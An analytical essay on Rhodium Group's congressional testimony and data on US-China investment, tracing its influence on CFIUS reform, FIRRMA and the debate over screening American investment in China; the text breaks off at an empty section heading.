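# Rhodium Group's congressional testimony and influence on US-China technology policy

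## The firm, its clients and its appearances before Congress

Rhodium Group is a private American research firm that studies China's economy and sells its analysis to companies, investors and governments. People in Washington debating trade and technology policy towards China draw on its figures on investment between the United States and China and on its studies of Chinese industry. Its staff have also testified, mostly to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on US-China relations.

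Daniel Rosen founded Rhodium Group after working in think tanks and government. The firm gives 2008 as its founding year. In 2000 and 2001, Rosen was a senior adviser at the White House's National Economic Council and National Security Council, where he worked on China's entry into the World Trade Organization, according to The Wire China's *Daniel Rosen Gets Situated on the China Bull Bear Spectrum* (2021). In his 2019 testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Is China's System A Concern for the US Economy and Manufacturing?*, he called the firm "a private research partnership" and said it had 16 researchers working on China.

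### The rules in dispute

Foreign direct investment (FDI) gives an investor a lasting stake in a business abroad, either by buying at least 10 percent of an existing company or by building a new operation. A Chinese manufacturer that buys an American parts maker or builds a plant in Ohio is making FDI, but a fund that buys 2 percent of a listed company is not. Many venture capital stakes are also below 10 percent, so measuring how much American money reaches Chinese start-ups requires a second set of figures.

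The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of government departments that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can approve a deal, attach conditions to it, or send it to the president, who can block it. Congress widened the committee's powers in 2018. Under outbound investment screening, the government reviews American investments abroad, above all in China, and may require notice of them or forbid them. Export controls forbid sales of goods and technology or require the seller to get a licence first.

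At the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Key Economic Strategies for Leveling the U.S.-China Playing Field* (2024), Commissioner Michael Wessel explained that outbound screening was meant to close a gap. The United States had tightened its export controls on semiconductors in October 2022, and he saw little sense in denying a Chinese industry American technology while American venture capital funds paid for its growth.

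It also matters where a witness testifies, because the elected members of a congressional committee can draft a bill, amend it and send it to the full chamber, while the Commission's appointed members, of whom there were twelve in 2024, can only investigate, report and recommend. Congress used to debate every year whether to renew China's ordinary trade terms. It gave up that debate when it made the terms permanent, and a representative of the Commission told the Senate Commerce Committee that Congress set up the Commission because it did not want to lose the annual review as well.

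A witness at the Commission is therefore one step further from legislation than a witness at a committee, and that step can take years. The Commission recommended outbound screening in 2021, and in May 2024 Wessel was still describing a mechanism that the administration was developing. But the Commission deals only with the relationship with China and must report to Congress on it every year, so it is more likely than a committee to publish a good table from a witness.

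### Seven appearances

Rhodium staff made at least seven appearances on China between 2013 and 2023:

- May 9, 2013: Thilo Hanemann, at the Commission's *Trends and Implications of Chinese Investment in the United States* (2013), on patterns of Chinese investment.
- January 26, 2017: Hanemann again, at the Commission's *Hearing on Chinese Investment in the United States* (2017), on trends in that investment and its impact.
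- March 7, 2019: Daniel Rosen, before the Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Security, on China's economic system and American commerce.
- January 28, 2021: Rosen, at the Commission's *U.S.-China Relations at the Chinese Communist Party's Centennial* (2021), on what China's policies mean for American interests.
- June 7, 2023: Noah Barkin, before the Senate Foreign Relations Subcommittee on Europe and Regional Security Cooperation, on aligning American and European policy towards China.
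- June 15, 2023: Barkin, at the Commission's *Europe, the United States, and Relations with China* (2023), on Europe's relations with China.
- August 21, 2023: Logan Wright, at the Commission, on China's financial system and economic slowdown.

Four people made all seven appearances. Five were before the Commission and two before Senate subcommittees.

Wright's testimony had little to do with technology, but it bears on how much the United States has to fear from China. The Commission's *August 21 2023 Hearing Transcript* (2023) lists him as the firm's director of China markets research and as a member of a panel on China's domestic finances. He argued that Americans underrated the weakness of China's economy and that Beijing was playing it down. He said the slowdown was structural because property, local government debt and credit growth were tied together and the long credit expansion had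 ended. According to *In China Hearing, Commissioners Ask About Investor Risk, But Witnesses Urge Caution*, a report on the hearing by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, he estimated that borrowers would have to restructure around $11 trillion of Chinese government and corporate debt even in the best case.

Rhodium Group's *Rhodium's Logan Wright Testifies Before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* quotes Wright as saying that "Beijing is no longer an economic pacing threat", a defence term for the rival against which a country measures its own plans. He did not expect China to overtake the United States in any significant measure of economic power within two decades if American growth continued at about its current rate. China could still overwhelm particular industries even if its overall economy grew slowly. In 2026, Rhodium Group was publishing research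 on such pressures, including China's rapid build-up of chemical plants. It also examined which exporting countries would lose most if China's exports kept rising at their present pace, among them Germany, France, Indonesia and the United States.

Barkin told the Senate subcommittee that Europe's relations with China had been getting worse for more than half a decade, and that European worries, once mostly about competitiveness and market access, had broadened. He advised Washington to work closely with the European Union on trade, technology and security. "If Europe has a strong partner in Washington," he said, Washington would have one in Europe. The firm quoted this line in *Rhodium's Noah Barkin Testifies before Senate Foreign Relations Subcommittee*. His advice rests on his knowledge of European capitals more than on any dataset. Barkin (2023), in *Testimony for the Senate Foreign Relations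 Subcommittee*, gave two affiliations on the first page, Rhodium and the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. Eight days later the Commission listed him under Rhodium alone.

Rhodium's research also reached the Commission through testimony that a list of the firm's appearances would omit. In March 2021 Adam Lysenko, formerly of Rhodium, testified for another company, Strider Technologies, at the Commission's hearing *U.S. Investment in China's Capital Markets and Military-Industrial Complex* (2021). In the first footnote of *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Lysenko (2021) explained that the testimony relied heavily on a January 2020 Rhodium report he had written with Hanemann and Rosen, and that he would draw on it without further attribution.

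In the same testimony, Lysenko reported that American investors took part in 29 percent of Chinese venture capital in 2020, measured by value. This figure can easily mislead because it counts the full value of every deal that included at least one American investor. If an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the whole $100 million counts. The 29 percent therefore reflects American participation in larger deals, and the American share of the money must have been lower. Measured by number of deals, American participation was 8 percent. Lysenko pointed out that both figures also miss some American investment, because they leave out Americans who invested through funds with Chinese managers.

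Congress and the Commission can also examine Rhodium's subjects without calling the firm. The May 2024 hearing had one panel on keeping key technologies from China and another on outbound investment. Rhodium had published on both subjects for years, but neither panel included a Rhodium witness. The outbound investment panel consisted of two think tank witnesses, Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute and Emily Kilcrease of the Center for a New American Security. Scissors had also appeared alongside Hanemann in 2013, when Scissors was at the Heritage Foundation.

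### Who pays

Rhodium Group describes its customers as companies, investors and governments that operate in China or do business with it. Technology, industrial, retail and services companies buy advice on strategy, including how to identify risks and find new sources of revenue. Institutional investors buy forecasts of China's economy, based on what the firm calls a "follow the money" approach to credit. Wright's testimony was in effect a public example of that work.

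Rhodium makes some of its writing public and reserves the rest for clients. In the autumn of 2026, the client-only notes included one on what Democrats planned to do about tariffs, technology and Taiwan if they won the midterm elections, and another on how long Washington and Beijing would extend their trade truce. The firm therefore sells forecasts of what Congress and the White House will do while also giving Congress evidence about policy.

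Rhodium also offers its data at different levels of detail. The China Cross-Border Monitor gives academics and journalists totals for China's investment abroad. A separate product, China Outbound Intelligence, covers individual transactions and the companies behind them. A congressional aide can quote a total from the Monitor but would need the kind of detail in China Outbound Intelligence to check it deal by deal.

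The firm has counted work with nonprofit partners as part of its mission since 2008. The main example is its work with the National Committee on United States-China Relations (NCUSCR), a nonprofit that promotes contact between the two countries. NCUSCR's *Rhodium Group*, a page of their joint events, covers reports on investment in both directions, a study of venture capital and a discussion of outbound screening. In 2018 the partners presented two studies of foreign direct investment in New York, Washington, Beijing and Shanghai, which suggests that they wanted readers in both countries. The Commission itself has also used public money to pay the firm for a report.

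The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, has the clearest interest in policy of Rhodium's sponsors. Rhodium wrote two reports for it, "Was Made in China 2025 Successful?" in May 2025 and "China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy" in May 2026. Made in China 2025 was a ten-year plan for catching up in advanced industries. Rosen described it to the Senate in 2019 as a turn back towards central planning, with targets for domestic content and Chinese control of intellectual property, backed by hundreds of billions of dollars. The Chamber speaks for companies that compete with the industries the plan favoured, and for companies that buy from or sell to those industries.

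Rhodium also sells a screening tool, China Investment Risk Analytics, which checks Chinese companies that issue shares or bonds, and whole portfolios of them, for exposure to sanctions, work in critical technologies, ties to the party-state and links to the military. Investors need most of this information only because governments have made rules about these matters.

### The objection to commercial research, and the replies

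A general objection to relying on firms of this kind for policy evidence is that their clients have money at stake in the rules. An export control can close a market to a chip company, and an investment ban can force a fund to sell its holdings. A research firm that depends on such clients has a reason to avoid conclusions that would drive them away, and it can do so without falsifying anything, by not covering a subject.

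Sponsors also choose the questions. A report whose figures are all correct may still tilt a debate because nobody paid for a report on a different question. The Chamber asked whether Made in China 2025 had worked. A consumer group might have asked what American households gained from cheap Chinese goods, and legislators would have had a different set of accurate numbers.

Rhodium also has its own interest in new restrictions, and would even if every client were neutral. Restrictions create demand for people who can explain them and for tools that help investors comply. Each new rule about military ties or critical technology makes a product like China Investment Risk Analytics more useful.

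Defenders of such firms can fairly answer that commissioned reports, such as the two for the Chamber, name their sponsors. That answer does little to address concerns about subscriptions, because the public does not know who pays for them or how much.

They can add that the clients want different things. A toolmaker with customers in Shanghai would like looser export controls, a manufacturer facing Chinese competition would like more protection, and an investor may care only about getting the forecast right. A firm that consistently favored one side would lose clients on the other. This argument seems to me too strong only where one industry dominates a firm's income, and it considerably weakens the first part of the objection. It doesn't answer the last part, because clients on every side need advice when the rules get more complicated.

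The firm's concern for its reputation is a better safeguard against error in some of its work than in the rest. An investor who loses money on a bad forecast of Chinese credit will notice and may cancel. Counts of past deals can also be checked, at least by rivals who keep their own. But an estimate of how many transactions a proposed law would catch, or of what China would have achieved without its subsidies, may never be clearly tested, and a firm can be wrong for years without hurting its reputation. Legislators should therefore rely more on the counts than on the estimates.

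The last reply is that think tanks have donors and trade associations have members. *Senate Hearing 116-564*, the official record of the March 2019 hearing, lists Rosen alongside an executive of the Information Technology Industry Council, which lobbies for technology companies, and a fellow of New America, a think tank. The Commission's witnesses in 2024 included partners in law firms. Even the National Committee, a charity, has corporate supporters. Excluding Rhodium would therefore not leave Congress with disinterested witnesses, though this does not make Rhodium itself disinterested.

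The testimony also offers some evidence that the firm was not spreading alarm to win business. Wright told the Commission that China was weaker than Americans thought. Rosen warned the Senate that "when firms reduce competition with fear-mongering our security is diminished", and wanted any disengagement to be selective and reversible. However, selective rules suit Rhodium as a seller of detailed information, because they oblige investors to find out exactly what a Chinese company makes and who controls it. A blanket ban on investment in China would need hardly any screening, and neither would free investment. Rosen's advice may well be right, and nothing suggests that he gave it for commercial reasons.

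The House requires private witnesses to disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing, but it does not require them to disclose their corporate clients. The Senate has no chamber-wide rule and leaves disclosure to its committees. In his 2019 written statement to senators, Rosen said that his firm was private and did not name any of its clients.

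### Four degrees of influence

Claims that a research firm "shaped" a policy usually conflate several things. The weakest is access, meaning that people with a say in policy listen to the firm. The seven appearances establish this. Citation in a report, a speech or the case for a bill is a little stronger. It shows that the firm's work was useful to the person quoting it, who may have already made up their mind and gone looking for a number to support their view.

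People give too much weight to agreement between the firm's advice and later policy, because on any large question many others will have given the same advice. Barkin was one of many people in 2023 who wanted Washington and Brussels to cooperate on China, so he could have claimed very little of the credit even if they had done so the next day.

Rhodium's work has had an effect if policy is different because of it. Showing this requires an account of what would probably have happened without the work. Good evidence would be a threshold in a law that matches Rhodium's figure and nobody else's, or a drafter's statement that a Rhodium study changed the text. Timing can rule out an effect if officials had settled on a measure before the study appeared. An official may also act on a client-only note without citing it, and the public record will probably never show that effect.

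## Testimony and data on Chinese investment in the debate over CFIUS

In the early 2010s, Chinese companies were buying enough American businesses to worry members of Congress. The car parts maker Wanxiang bought A123 Systems, a failing battery manufacturer in Massachusetts, and the state oil company CNOOC bought a Canadian producer with leases in the United States. CFIUS could review such purchases one at a time, but legislators also wanted to know how many there were, what they were worth and who was behind them, and they relied on private researchers for that information.

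### Why official figures fell short

Official statistics on direct investment track money as it crosses borders, but Chinese money often passes through other places on the way to its destination. Derek Scissors told the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in May 2013 that Beijing's data showed 40 to 60 percent of China's outward investment going to Hong Kong, when it only passed through. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the Commerce Department agency that compiles the American figures, put the stock of Chinese direct investment in the United States at $3.8 billion at the end of 2011, or $9.5 billion when it traced each investment to its ultimate owner.

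Thilo Hanemann, who ran Rhodium's research on cross-border investment, thought the companies had gone through Hong Kong because the lawyers and bankers they needed were there, not because they were hiding. But the official figures had other weaknesses. In May 2013 the latest ones were almost a year and a half old, and the agencies often withheld details of ownership and employment to protect companies' confidentiality. To get better data, Congress had followed a 2011 recommendation from the Commission and told the Commerce Department to report every year on Chinese investment in the United States.

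### Counting deal by deal

Rhodium's staff searched regulatory filings, news reports and commercial merger databases for Chinese acquisitions of American companies and for greenfield projects, in which Chinese companies built plants or offices from scratch. They recorded every deal worth at least $1 million that met the 10 percent threshold for FDI.

Suppose a Chinese group uses a Cayman Islands subsidiary to buy an Ohio car parts maker for $80 million. BEA's main series attributes the purchase to the Cayman Islands, while its ultimate-owner series, which comes out much later, attributes it to China. Rhodium records $80 million under China, Ohio and car parts. If the parts maker then lends $20 million to its Chinese parent, BEA subtracts the loan. Rhodium does not, because its method leaves out money flowing back to the parent and captures few loans within a company. Rhodium's running total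 can therefore exceed the official figure for the stock of Chinese investment even when neither contains a mistake.

Scissors's tracker of Chinese investments would omit the Ohio purchase because it covers only investments of at least $100 million. It also starts in 2005, five years later than Rhodium's totals. But it includes stakes below 10 percent, leaving out only bonds. In 2007, a Chinese sovereign wealth fund bought a stake of nearly 10 percent in Morgan Stanley, which counts toward his total but not Rhodium's.

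In his written statement for the Commission's January 2017 hearing, Hanemann (2017), in *Chinese Direct Investment in the United States*, set out the competing totals for 2015:

| Who counted | What they counted | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| BEA, by immediate source | Official FDI stock | 14.8 |
| BEA, by ultimate owner | Official FDI stock | 20.8 |
| China's Ministry of Commerce | Official FDI stock | 40.8 |
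| Rhodium | FDI deals of $1 million or more since 2000 | 63.8 |
| Scissors | Non-bond investments of $100 million or more since 2005 | 95.4 |

(Hanemann gave the ministry's figure as $47 billion in his text and $40.8 billion in his chart.)

Tracing ownership adds only $6 billion to BEA's figure, leaving it $43 billion below Rhodium's. Either BEA's tracing misses a good deal of offshore money, or most of the gap comes from timing and from the difference between adding up deals and measuring a net stock. The totals alone are not enough to determine which. A legislator could have quoted a source correctly and put Chinese investment at either $15 billion or $95 billion.

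The sources also showed different trends. BEA's figures for annual flows fluctuated between $1 billion and $5 billion from 2011 to 2015, while Rhodium's count reached $15.3 billion in 2015.

Scissors and Rhodium also disagreed about how much of the investment came from the Chinese state, which mattered more to Congress than the total. For the years up to 2012, Scissors attributed 86 percent of the value to state entities and Rhodium 63 percent. Much of the difference comes from China's main sovereign wealth fund, whose investments made up over two-fifths of Scissors's American total. Rhodium counted only one of them because the others were too small a share of the companies involved.

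### The 2013 hearing

Hanemann and Scissors testified on May 9, 2013, with Andrew Szamosszegi, a trade consultant who had written an earlier report for the Commission. Szamosszegi said he had relied heavily on their work. Hanemann reported 633 Chinese deals between 2000 and 2012, worth $23.1 billion. Of these, 445 were greenfield projects, which accounted for only 15 percent of the money. Annual investment was usually below $1 billion before 2008 and reached $6.7 billion in 2012.

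He told the commissioners that his total was about double the latest official figure, but that figure was for 2011. At the end of 2011, Rhodium's total was about $16.4 billion, or 1.7 times BEA's ultimate-owner figure.

Hanemann's testimony was mostly reassuring. China supplied less than 4 percent of the direct investment that entered the United States in 2012. Companies with Chinese majority owners employed more than 30,000 Americans, up from about 10,000 in 2007, but this increase doesn't measure job creation because buying a company only transfers existing jobs. Hanemann saw no pattern of buyers stripping assets and moving jobs to China, though he said the record was probably too short for a final judgment.

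Commissioner Jeffrey Fiedler complained that the witnesses' numbers were "all over the lot" and asked why the country should want money from people who would not identify themselves. He said anyone opening a pastry shop in Washington had to say who they were. Hanemann thought tracking every small shareholding would be too onerous, but he was open to disclosure above some threshold.

Commissioner Larry Wortzel objected to the firm's definition of a private company, which allowed up to 20 percent government ownership. He said that American rules treated 10 percent as implying control, and that government ownership in a one-party state meant government direction. Hanemann replied that a threshold of zero would make almost every listed Chinese company count as state-owned, because state banks and pension funds held small stakes in them. He conceded that 20 percent was "a little bit of an arbitrary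 threshold."

Scissors gave the more useful answer when Commissioner James Talent returned to the point. He said ownership made no difference in telecommunications, because no private Chinese company could refuse a demand from the Party, but it did matter in steel, where state companies could use their privileges at home to drive American competitors out of business. So no single ownership percentage can serve both security and competition policy. By 2017 Hanemann was also warning that dividing companies into state and private by their nominal shareholdings was problematic for policy analysis.

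Michael Wessel asked what the government would need to produce comparable data itself. Hanemann wanted more money for BEA, which had dropped some of its work because it lacked funds. "What's your budget versus BEA's?" Wessel asked, to laughter. Wessel also told the panel that when American trade officials asked how he knew so much about Chinese deals, he had referred them to the three witnesses' work.

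### Whether outsiders can check the count

Commissioner Katherine Tobin raised the most serious objection to the data when she asked whether a member of Congress could look up the deals behind the totals. According to the transcript of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Hanemann said that the public could see only aggregates, such as those by industry and ownership. The firm kept the individual deals private because the database had taken so much labor to build. He offered to work with congressional staff and said the firm already collaborated with academics.

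The offer was reasonable for a business that sells its data, but it only partly meets the objection. It lets a staff member who sees the deals correct an error privately, though everyone else in the debate still has to trust the total.

Scissors's public tracker provides a partial check on Rhodium's figures for large deals, which account for most of the money. Five Chinese investors made up about 37 percent of all the investment Rhodium had counted from 2000 through the end of 2016. Small deals are harder to check, and some of them matter more for security. Scissors opened his own testimony with the sale of Memsic, a Boston microelectronics company, as a case CFIUS ought to examine, though the deal, at about $90 million, was too small for his tracker.

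Rhodium's data could be accurate and still mislead readers about where Chinese investment took place. When Commissioner Carolyn Bartholomew asked why Hanemann's map showed no Chinese investment in North Dakota during an oil boom, he explained that Rhodium assigned each purchase to the state where the American company had its headquarters, so shale investments mostly appeared under Texas. Legislators care a good deal about local figures, and by May 2017 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2017) was presenting Rhodium's work alongside a study of Chinese investment by congressional district.

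### The 2016 report and the 2017 hearing

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2016) then paid Rhodium for a full study and published it on December 8, 2016. The study combined the deal data with interviews of officials, executives and researchers in both countries.

They concluded that the American screening system had worked well so far. CFIUS had stopped dangerous acquisitions and let the great majority of deals through, and the data showed little or no harm. They cautioned that this might not last, because China had a state-dominated economy, no rule of law and a growing rivalry with the United States. If Chinese companies in concentrated industries began colluding under state direction, the United States might need new ways of screening them.

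The authors found no compelling evidence that Beijing's industrial policy explained Chinese investment in general, but they made an exception for semiconductors. Chinese companies had invested only $200 million in the American chip industry before 2014. In 2014 and 2015, after Beijing launched a drive to build up its own chip industry, Chinese companies completed deals worth more than $800 million and failed in several other bids. Even so, chips made up less than 2 percent of the Chinese investment Rhodium had counted by then, so total investment was a poor measure of the risk.

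Rhodium Group's *Chinese Investment in the United States; Recent Trends and the Policy Agenda* states in its summary that China's worldwide FDI grew from $3 billion in 2005 to $123 billion in 2015, an average of 27 percent a year. Those amounts imply a rate of about 45 percent. A rate of 27 percent would fit a starting figure of about $11 billion.

Hanemann presented the findings on January 26, 2017, along with a new figure for Chinese investment in 2016 of $45.6 billion, three times the 2015 level. Wessel, who chaired the hearing with Commissioner Robin Cleveland, cited it as "nearly $46 billion". He praised the firm's tracking but said the data were still too coarse. Cleveland took from the report that most theft of trade secrets had no connection with direct investment. If so, tighter screening of acquisitions would not prevent most of the theft.

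Hanemann saw no "immediate urgency to change the CFIUS mandate or processes". He asked Congress to give CFIUS enough staff and money for its growing caseload, and to equip regulators to watch research partnerships, technology licensing and the financing of young technology companies. He also wanted an investment treaty that would open more of China's economy to American companies, and an end to any loopholes that let Chinese state-owned companies claim immunity in American courts.

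Others at the hearing were more worried. Atkinson (2017), who headed the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accepted that some Chinese investments were individually good for the economy, but argued that many formed part of a state strategy to capture important industries. He said at least a third came from state-owned enterprises. Hanemann put that share at 27 percent cumulatively and 21 percent for 2016. Rhodium's numbers imply about 31 percent at the end of 2015, so the two men's estimates were fairly close. They disagreed about how much the Chinese government directed companies it did not own.

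The Commission had already gone further than its contractor in its November 2016 annual report, which recommended barring Chinese state-owned enterprises from investing in the United States, as the legal advisory firm MassPoint noted. By Rhodium's figures, such a ban would have covered about $9.6 billion of the $45.6 billion that Chinese companies invested in 2016.

### The making of FIRRMA

The campaign to widen CFIUS's powers began before Hanemann advised against hurrying. Rhodium Group's *Record Deal Making in 2016 Pushes Cumulative Chinese FDI in the US*, written before Donald Trump took office, described "serious efforts underway on Capitol Hill" to expand the committee's mandate and a surge in letters opposing particular Chinese acquisitions. Senator John Cornyn and Representative Robert Pittenger introduced FIRRMA in November 2017, and Trump signed it in August 2018.

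None of Rhodium's seven known appearances fell between January 2017 and March 2019, the period in which Congress wrote and passed the law. Scissors, its chief rival in counting Chinese deals, did testify on January 9, 2018, to the House subcommittee that was examining CFIUS (Scissors 2018, *Chinese Investment Still Rising Globally; Tough Choices for the US*).

Rhodium's figures could support the case for action, since a threefold rise in Chinese investment in a year suggested that CFIUS would have far more to review. They were much less useful for deciding what the law should cover. FIRRMA's main addition was authority to review certain investments too small to give the foreign investor control, such as a minority stake with a board seat or access to sensitive technology. It also covered property near military bases. Rhodium's series left out every stake below 10 percent, and Hanemann had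 acknowledged that it undercounted real estate, so drafters could not use its totals to work out how many deals were escaping review.

### Why Chinese investment fell

Chinese investment was already falling when Congress took up the bill. Rhodium Group's *Chinese FDI in the US in 2017* (2018) put completed deals at $29 billion in 2017, down 35 percent. Newly announced acquisitions fell by more than 90 percent, to $8.7 billion. The drop in announcements better reflects investors' decisions at the time, because many of the deals completed in 2017 dated from the year before. Rhodium later counted only about $5 billion in completed Chinese deals for 2018.

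Rhodium blamed the collapse in new deals in 2017 mainly on Beijing's controls on money leaving the country, and secondarily on tougher American regulators. FIRRMA cannot have caused the collapse, and most of its provisions took effect only in 2020. Hanemann had described Beijing's controls to the Commission in January 2017, before the fall showed in the annual totals. More than $150 billion had been leaving China each quarter in late 2015. China's central bank had asked banks to check currency conversions more closely, and in November 2016 the government discouraged large deals and those made mainly for financial returns.

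Beijing's controls could have hit the United States hard even if Chinese investment was still rising worldwide, as the title of Scissors's testimony suggests. The controls were selective, and the United States had attracted a lot of the investment they targeted. Three of the biggest buyers, HNA, Wanda and Anbang, had put billions into hotels, property and entertainment. It seems likely that Beijing caused most of the initial drop and that CFIUS added to it with the powers it already had. FIRRMA may do more to explain why the money did not come back.

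In his March 2019 testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, Rosen described the reversal as part of a broader pattern. He said that under Xi Jinping, China had tried to free its capital flows, open its stock markets and give state companies independent boards, but had retreated each time after a crisis. In his view, Beijing had meant its reforms but had been unable to complete them. He argued that the United States still had to respond, because subsidized credit and politically guided regulation in such a large economy hurt companies elsewhere. For example, foreign companies seeking merger approval in China were six times more likely to face a review.

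Rosen advised the United States to keep its responses provisional, partial and peaceful, and to keep accepting most Chinese direct investment. His diagnosis supports making the responses provisional, because if China had stalled for lack of ability, it might start again, and Washington would want restrictions it could lift. He gave this advice seven months after FIRRMA became law, so it could influence only how officials used the new powers.

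### How far the figures influenced the law

Rhodium plainly had access to the Commission, which heard testimony from Hanemann twice and bought a report from the firm. Wessel also cited Rhodium's 2016 total. Congress's decisions only partly matched Hanemann's advice. It gave CFIUS new money, as he had urged, but anyone who followed the committee's caseload could have recommended that. It also changed the committee's mandate, which he had said was not urgent.

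The case that Rhodium influenced FIRRMA is weak. The push for a new law began before Rhodium's 2017 testimony, and the firm's figures did not measure the small stakes that the law brought under review. Without Rhodium, members of Congress would still have had Scissors's tracker, which showed a total one and a half times as large and a higher share for the Chinese state, and it would probably have given them at least as much reason to act.

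## The 43 percent estimate and the screening of American investment in China

Early drafts of FIRRMA would have let CFIUS review some American investments abroad, such as joint ventures in China. Congress removed those provisions before passing the law in 2018, partly because of pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Congress tightened export controls instead.

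Richard Ashooh, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department in those years, gave a kinder explanation in September 2022 testimony, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining Outbound Investment* (2023). He said the central issue in the debate had been technology transfer, which was a matter for export controls. By then he worked for Lam Research, a chipmaking equipment company that may well have preferred rules it already knew.

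The idea of screening outbound investment returned during the pandemic, when Americans ran short of protective equipment and computer chips. Senator Bob Casey, a Pennsylvania Democrat, blamed the shortages on decades of companies moving production abroad. In May 2021 he and John Cornyn, the Texas Republican who had sponsored FIRRMA, introduced the National Critical Capabilities Defense Act (NCCDA).

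### What the bill covered

The NCCDA would have required American businesses to notify a new government committee before moving a "national critical capability" to a foreign adversary or a country with a non-market economy. China was a primary target, though the bill did not name it. The Office of the US Trade Representative, which negotiates trade agreements, would have led the committee. If the committee found an unacceptable risk, it could have recommended that the president block the deal. It could also have reviewed deals that companies failed to report, and it would have had to open a review whenever the leading members of any of a dozen congressional committees asked for one.

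The bill named four areas of critical capability: medical supplies, disaster recovery, military and intelligence needs, and critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure covered 16 sectors, from agriculture to nuclear power. The new committee would also have had to examine eleven industries for capabilities to add.

### How Rhodium reached 43 percent

On January 25, 2022, House leaders put a version of the bill into a large package on China and semiconductors. Rhodium published its estimate the next day in *An Outbound Investment Screening Regime for the United States?*, a study by Hanemann, Witzke and colleagues (2022) for the National Committee on US-China Relations.

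The authors started with 6,309 American acquisitions and greenfield projects in China from 2000 to 2019, using a database like the one Rhodium kept for Chinese deals in the United States. They matched Rhodium's industry category for each deal to the four areas in the bill. For critical infrastructure, they used the 16 sectors listed by the government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defined the term in the same words as the bill.

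They found that about 2,700 of the deals, or 43 percent, were in industries the bill treated as critical. These deals were worth $110 billion, or 45 percent of the $243 billion total. They averaged about $41 million each, against $37 million for the rest, so the covered industries' share of the value was not due to a few giant projects. Most of these deals came under critical infrastructure, and the largest groups were car equipment, chemicals and industrial machinery.

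### What the number could not show

Within those industries, the bill applied mainly to transactions that "shift or relocate" a critical capability to a country of concern, which can't be determined from a deal's industry alone. For example, one American company might build a chemical plant near Shanghai to supply Chinese customers and keep all its American plants running. Another might close a plant in Ohio and rebuild it in China. Rhodium's method counts both investments, though the bill was plainly aimed at the second and might not have covered the first.

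The authors gave the harder case of an American carmaker refitting its existing Chinese factory to produce electric vehicles. They thought the bill's wording could be read to mean that the carmaker was shifting a critical capability or that it was only keeping an old factory in business.

The government's list of sectors probably inflated the count too. The bill referred to systems and assets "so vital" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on the country. Few car parts factories would meet that test, but the list covers all vehicle manufacturing.

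Other features of the method also lowered the estimate. It covered only the four areas already in the bill, not anything the committee might have added from the other eleven industries. It also left out venture capital. The authors estimated that American investors had put nearly $60 billion of venture capital into China since 2010, counting only the American share of each funding round. The bill also covered some deals outside China, even inside the United States, if the other party was under Chinese influence.

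The study's summary said that "up to" 43 percent of American FDI would have been covered, but the figure was not a ceiling, because the estimate had errors in both directions. It was the share of past deals in certain industries, and the body of the study calls it a historical snapshot, not an estimate of how many future deals the government would review.

They wanted Congress to narrow its definitions, because many of the deals probably posed no threat to American supply chains and because members of Congress could start reviews for political ends. This argument didn't depend on a precise number. If car parts and chemicals dominate a list of critical capabilities, the list is broad whether the true share is 30 percent or 60. They also warned that China's data laws might forbid companies to hand over the information a review would require.

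Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a political scientist at Indiana University who had worked on CFIUS cases at the State Department, raised a more basic difficulty at the September 2022 hearing. In *Bauerle Danzman testifies to the Senate Banking Committee on examining outbound investment* (2023), the published version of her testimony, she argued that sectors were too broad a unit for judging security risk. A company selling office software in China and one researching advanced chips there may both count as information technology, though only the chip research is likely to concern the Pentagon. The available data included too little detail about what the Chinese businesses did. Her point applies to Rhodium's estimate, though she was not criticizing it.

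### Who used the estimate

The press made the number sound firmer than it was. Bloomberg reported that up to 43 percent of deals "would likely have fallen under the screening", though it also repeated the report's warning about the historical snapshot. Wong's *US-China investment at risk of slowdown under Senate proposal*, in the *South China Morning Post*, described the same share of investment as meriting review, which suggests that someone had found a reason to look at each deal. Rhodium is partly to blame, since it wrote in both its summary and its conclusion that the deals "would have been covered".

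The House passed its package, which included the bill, in early February despite the estimate. The bill's Senate sponsors used larger figures at the September 2022 hearing. Casey cited $152 billion of American investment in Chinese state-owned enterprises and $54 billion in Chinese military companies, and Cornyn cited $2.3 trillion as the market value of all American investment in China. That total presumably includes ordinary shareholdings, which the NCCDA was not designed to screen.

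Neither Casey nor Cornyn used Rhodium's figure in his oral or written statement. A senator who supported the bill could have cited it to say that Americans had put $110 billion into Chinese industries critical to US security.

The 43 percent estimate would have been even more useful to opponents, but neither Thomas Feddo nor Robert Strayer mentioned it in his written statement. Feddo, who had overseen CFIUS at the Treasury, told the senators that they needed to know how many transactions a new system would capture. Strayer, of the Information Technology Industry Council, asked for a narrow list of technologies. The only number that Bauerle Danzman took from the study was the $779 billion in assets that American multinationals held in China, which Rhodium had taken from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

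Business lobbyists argued that the bill was too broad without Rhodium's help. In a letter that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) published that June, eleven associations told Congress that the bill appeared to cover "nearly every sector of the U.S. manufacturing and agricultural economy". A study that left 57 percent of deals outside the bill would have done little to support that claim. The estimate was also going out of date, because the sponsors had circulated a revised draft on June 13. They called the draft refined, but a legal commentary on JD Supra still described it as extremely broad.

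Think tanks used the study as background. *Sand in the Silicon*, which Bauerle Danzman and Emily Kilcrease wrote for the Atlantic Council and the Center for a New American Security in September 2022, cites it in a footnote to the statement that the stakes were high. Senator Casey then quoted *Sand in the Silicon* in his written testimony, for its point that export controls cannot stop an investor from passing on management skill. That point did not depend on Rhodium's data.

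The sponsors did not mention Rhodium when they responded to criticism that the bill was too broad. DeLauro and Pascrell (2022), the bill's leading Democrats in the House, told the Senate committee in their *Statement for the Record* that the bill would subject a "tailored set" of investments in specific sectors to review, and that the Commission had unanimously recommended it. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of unions, supported the bill, as did groups of domestic manufacturers, so the dispute was partly between those manufacturers and companies that produced abroad.

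### From the bill to the executive order

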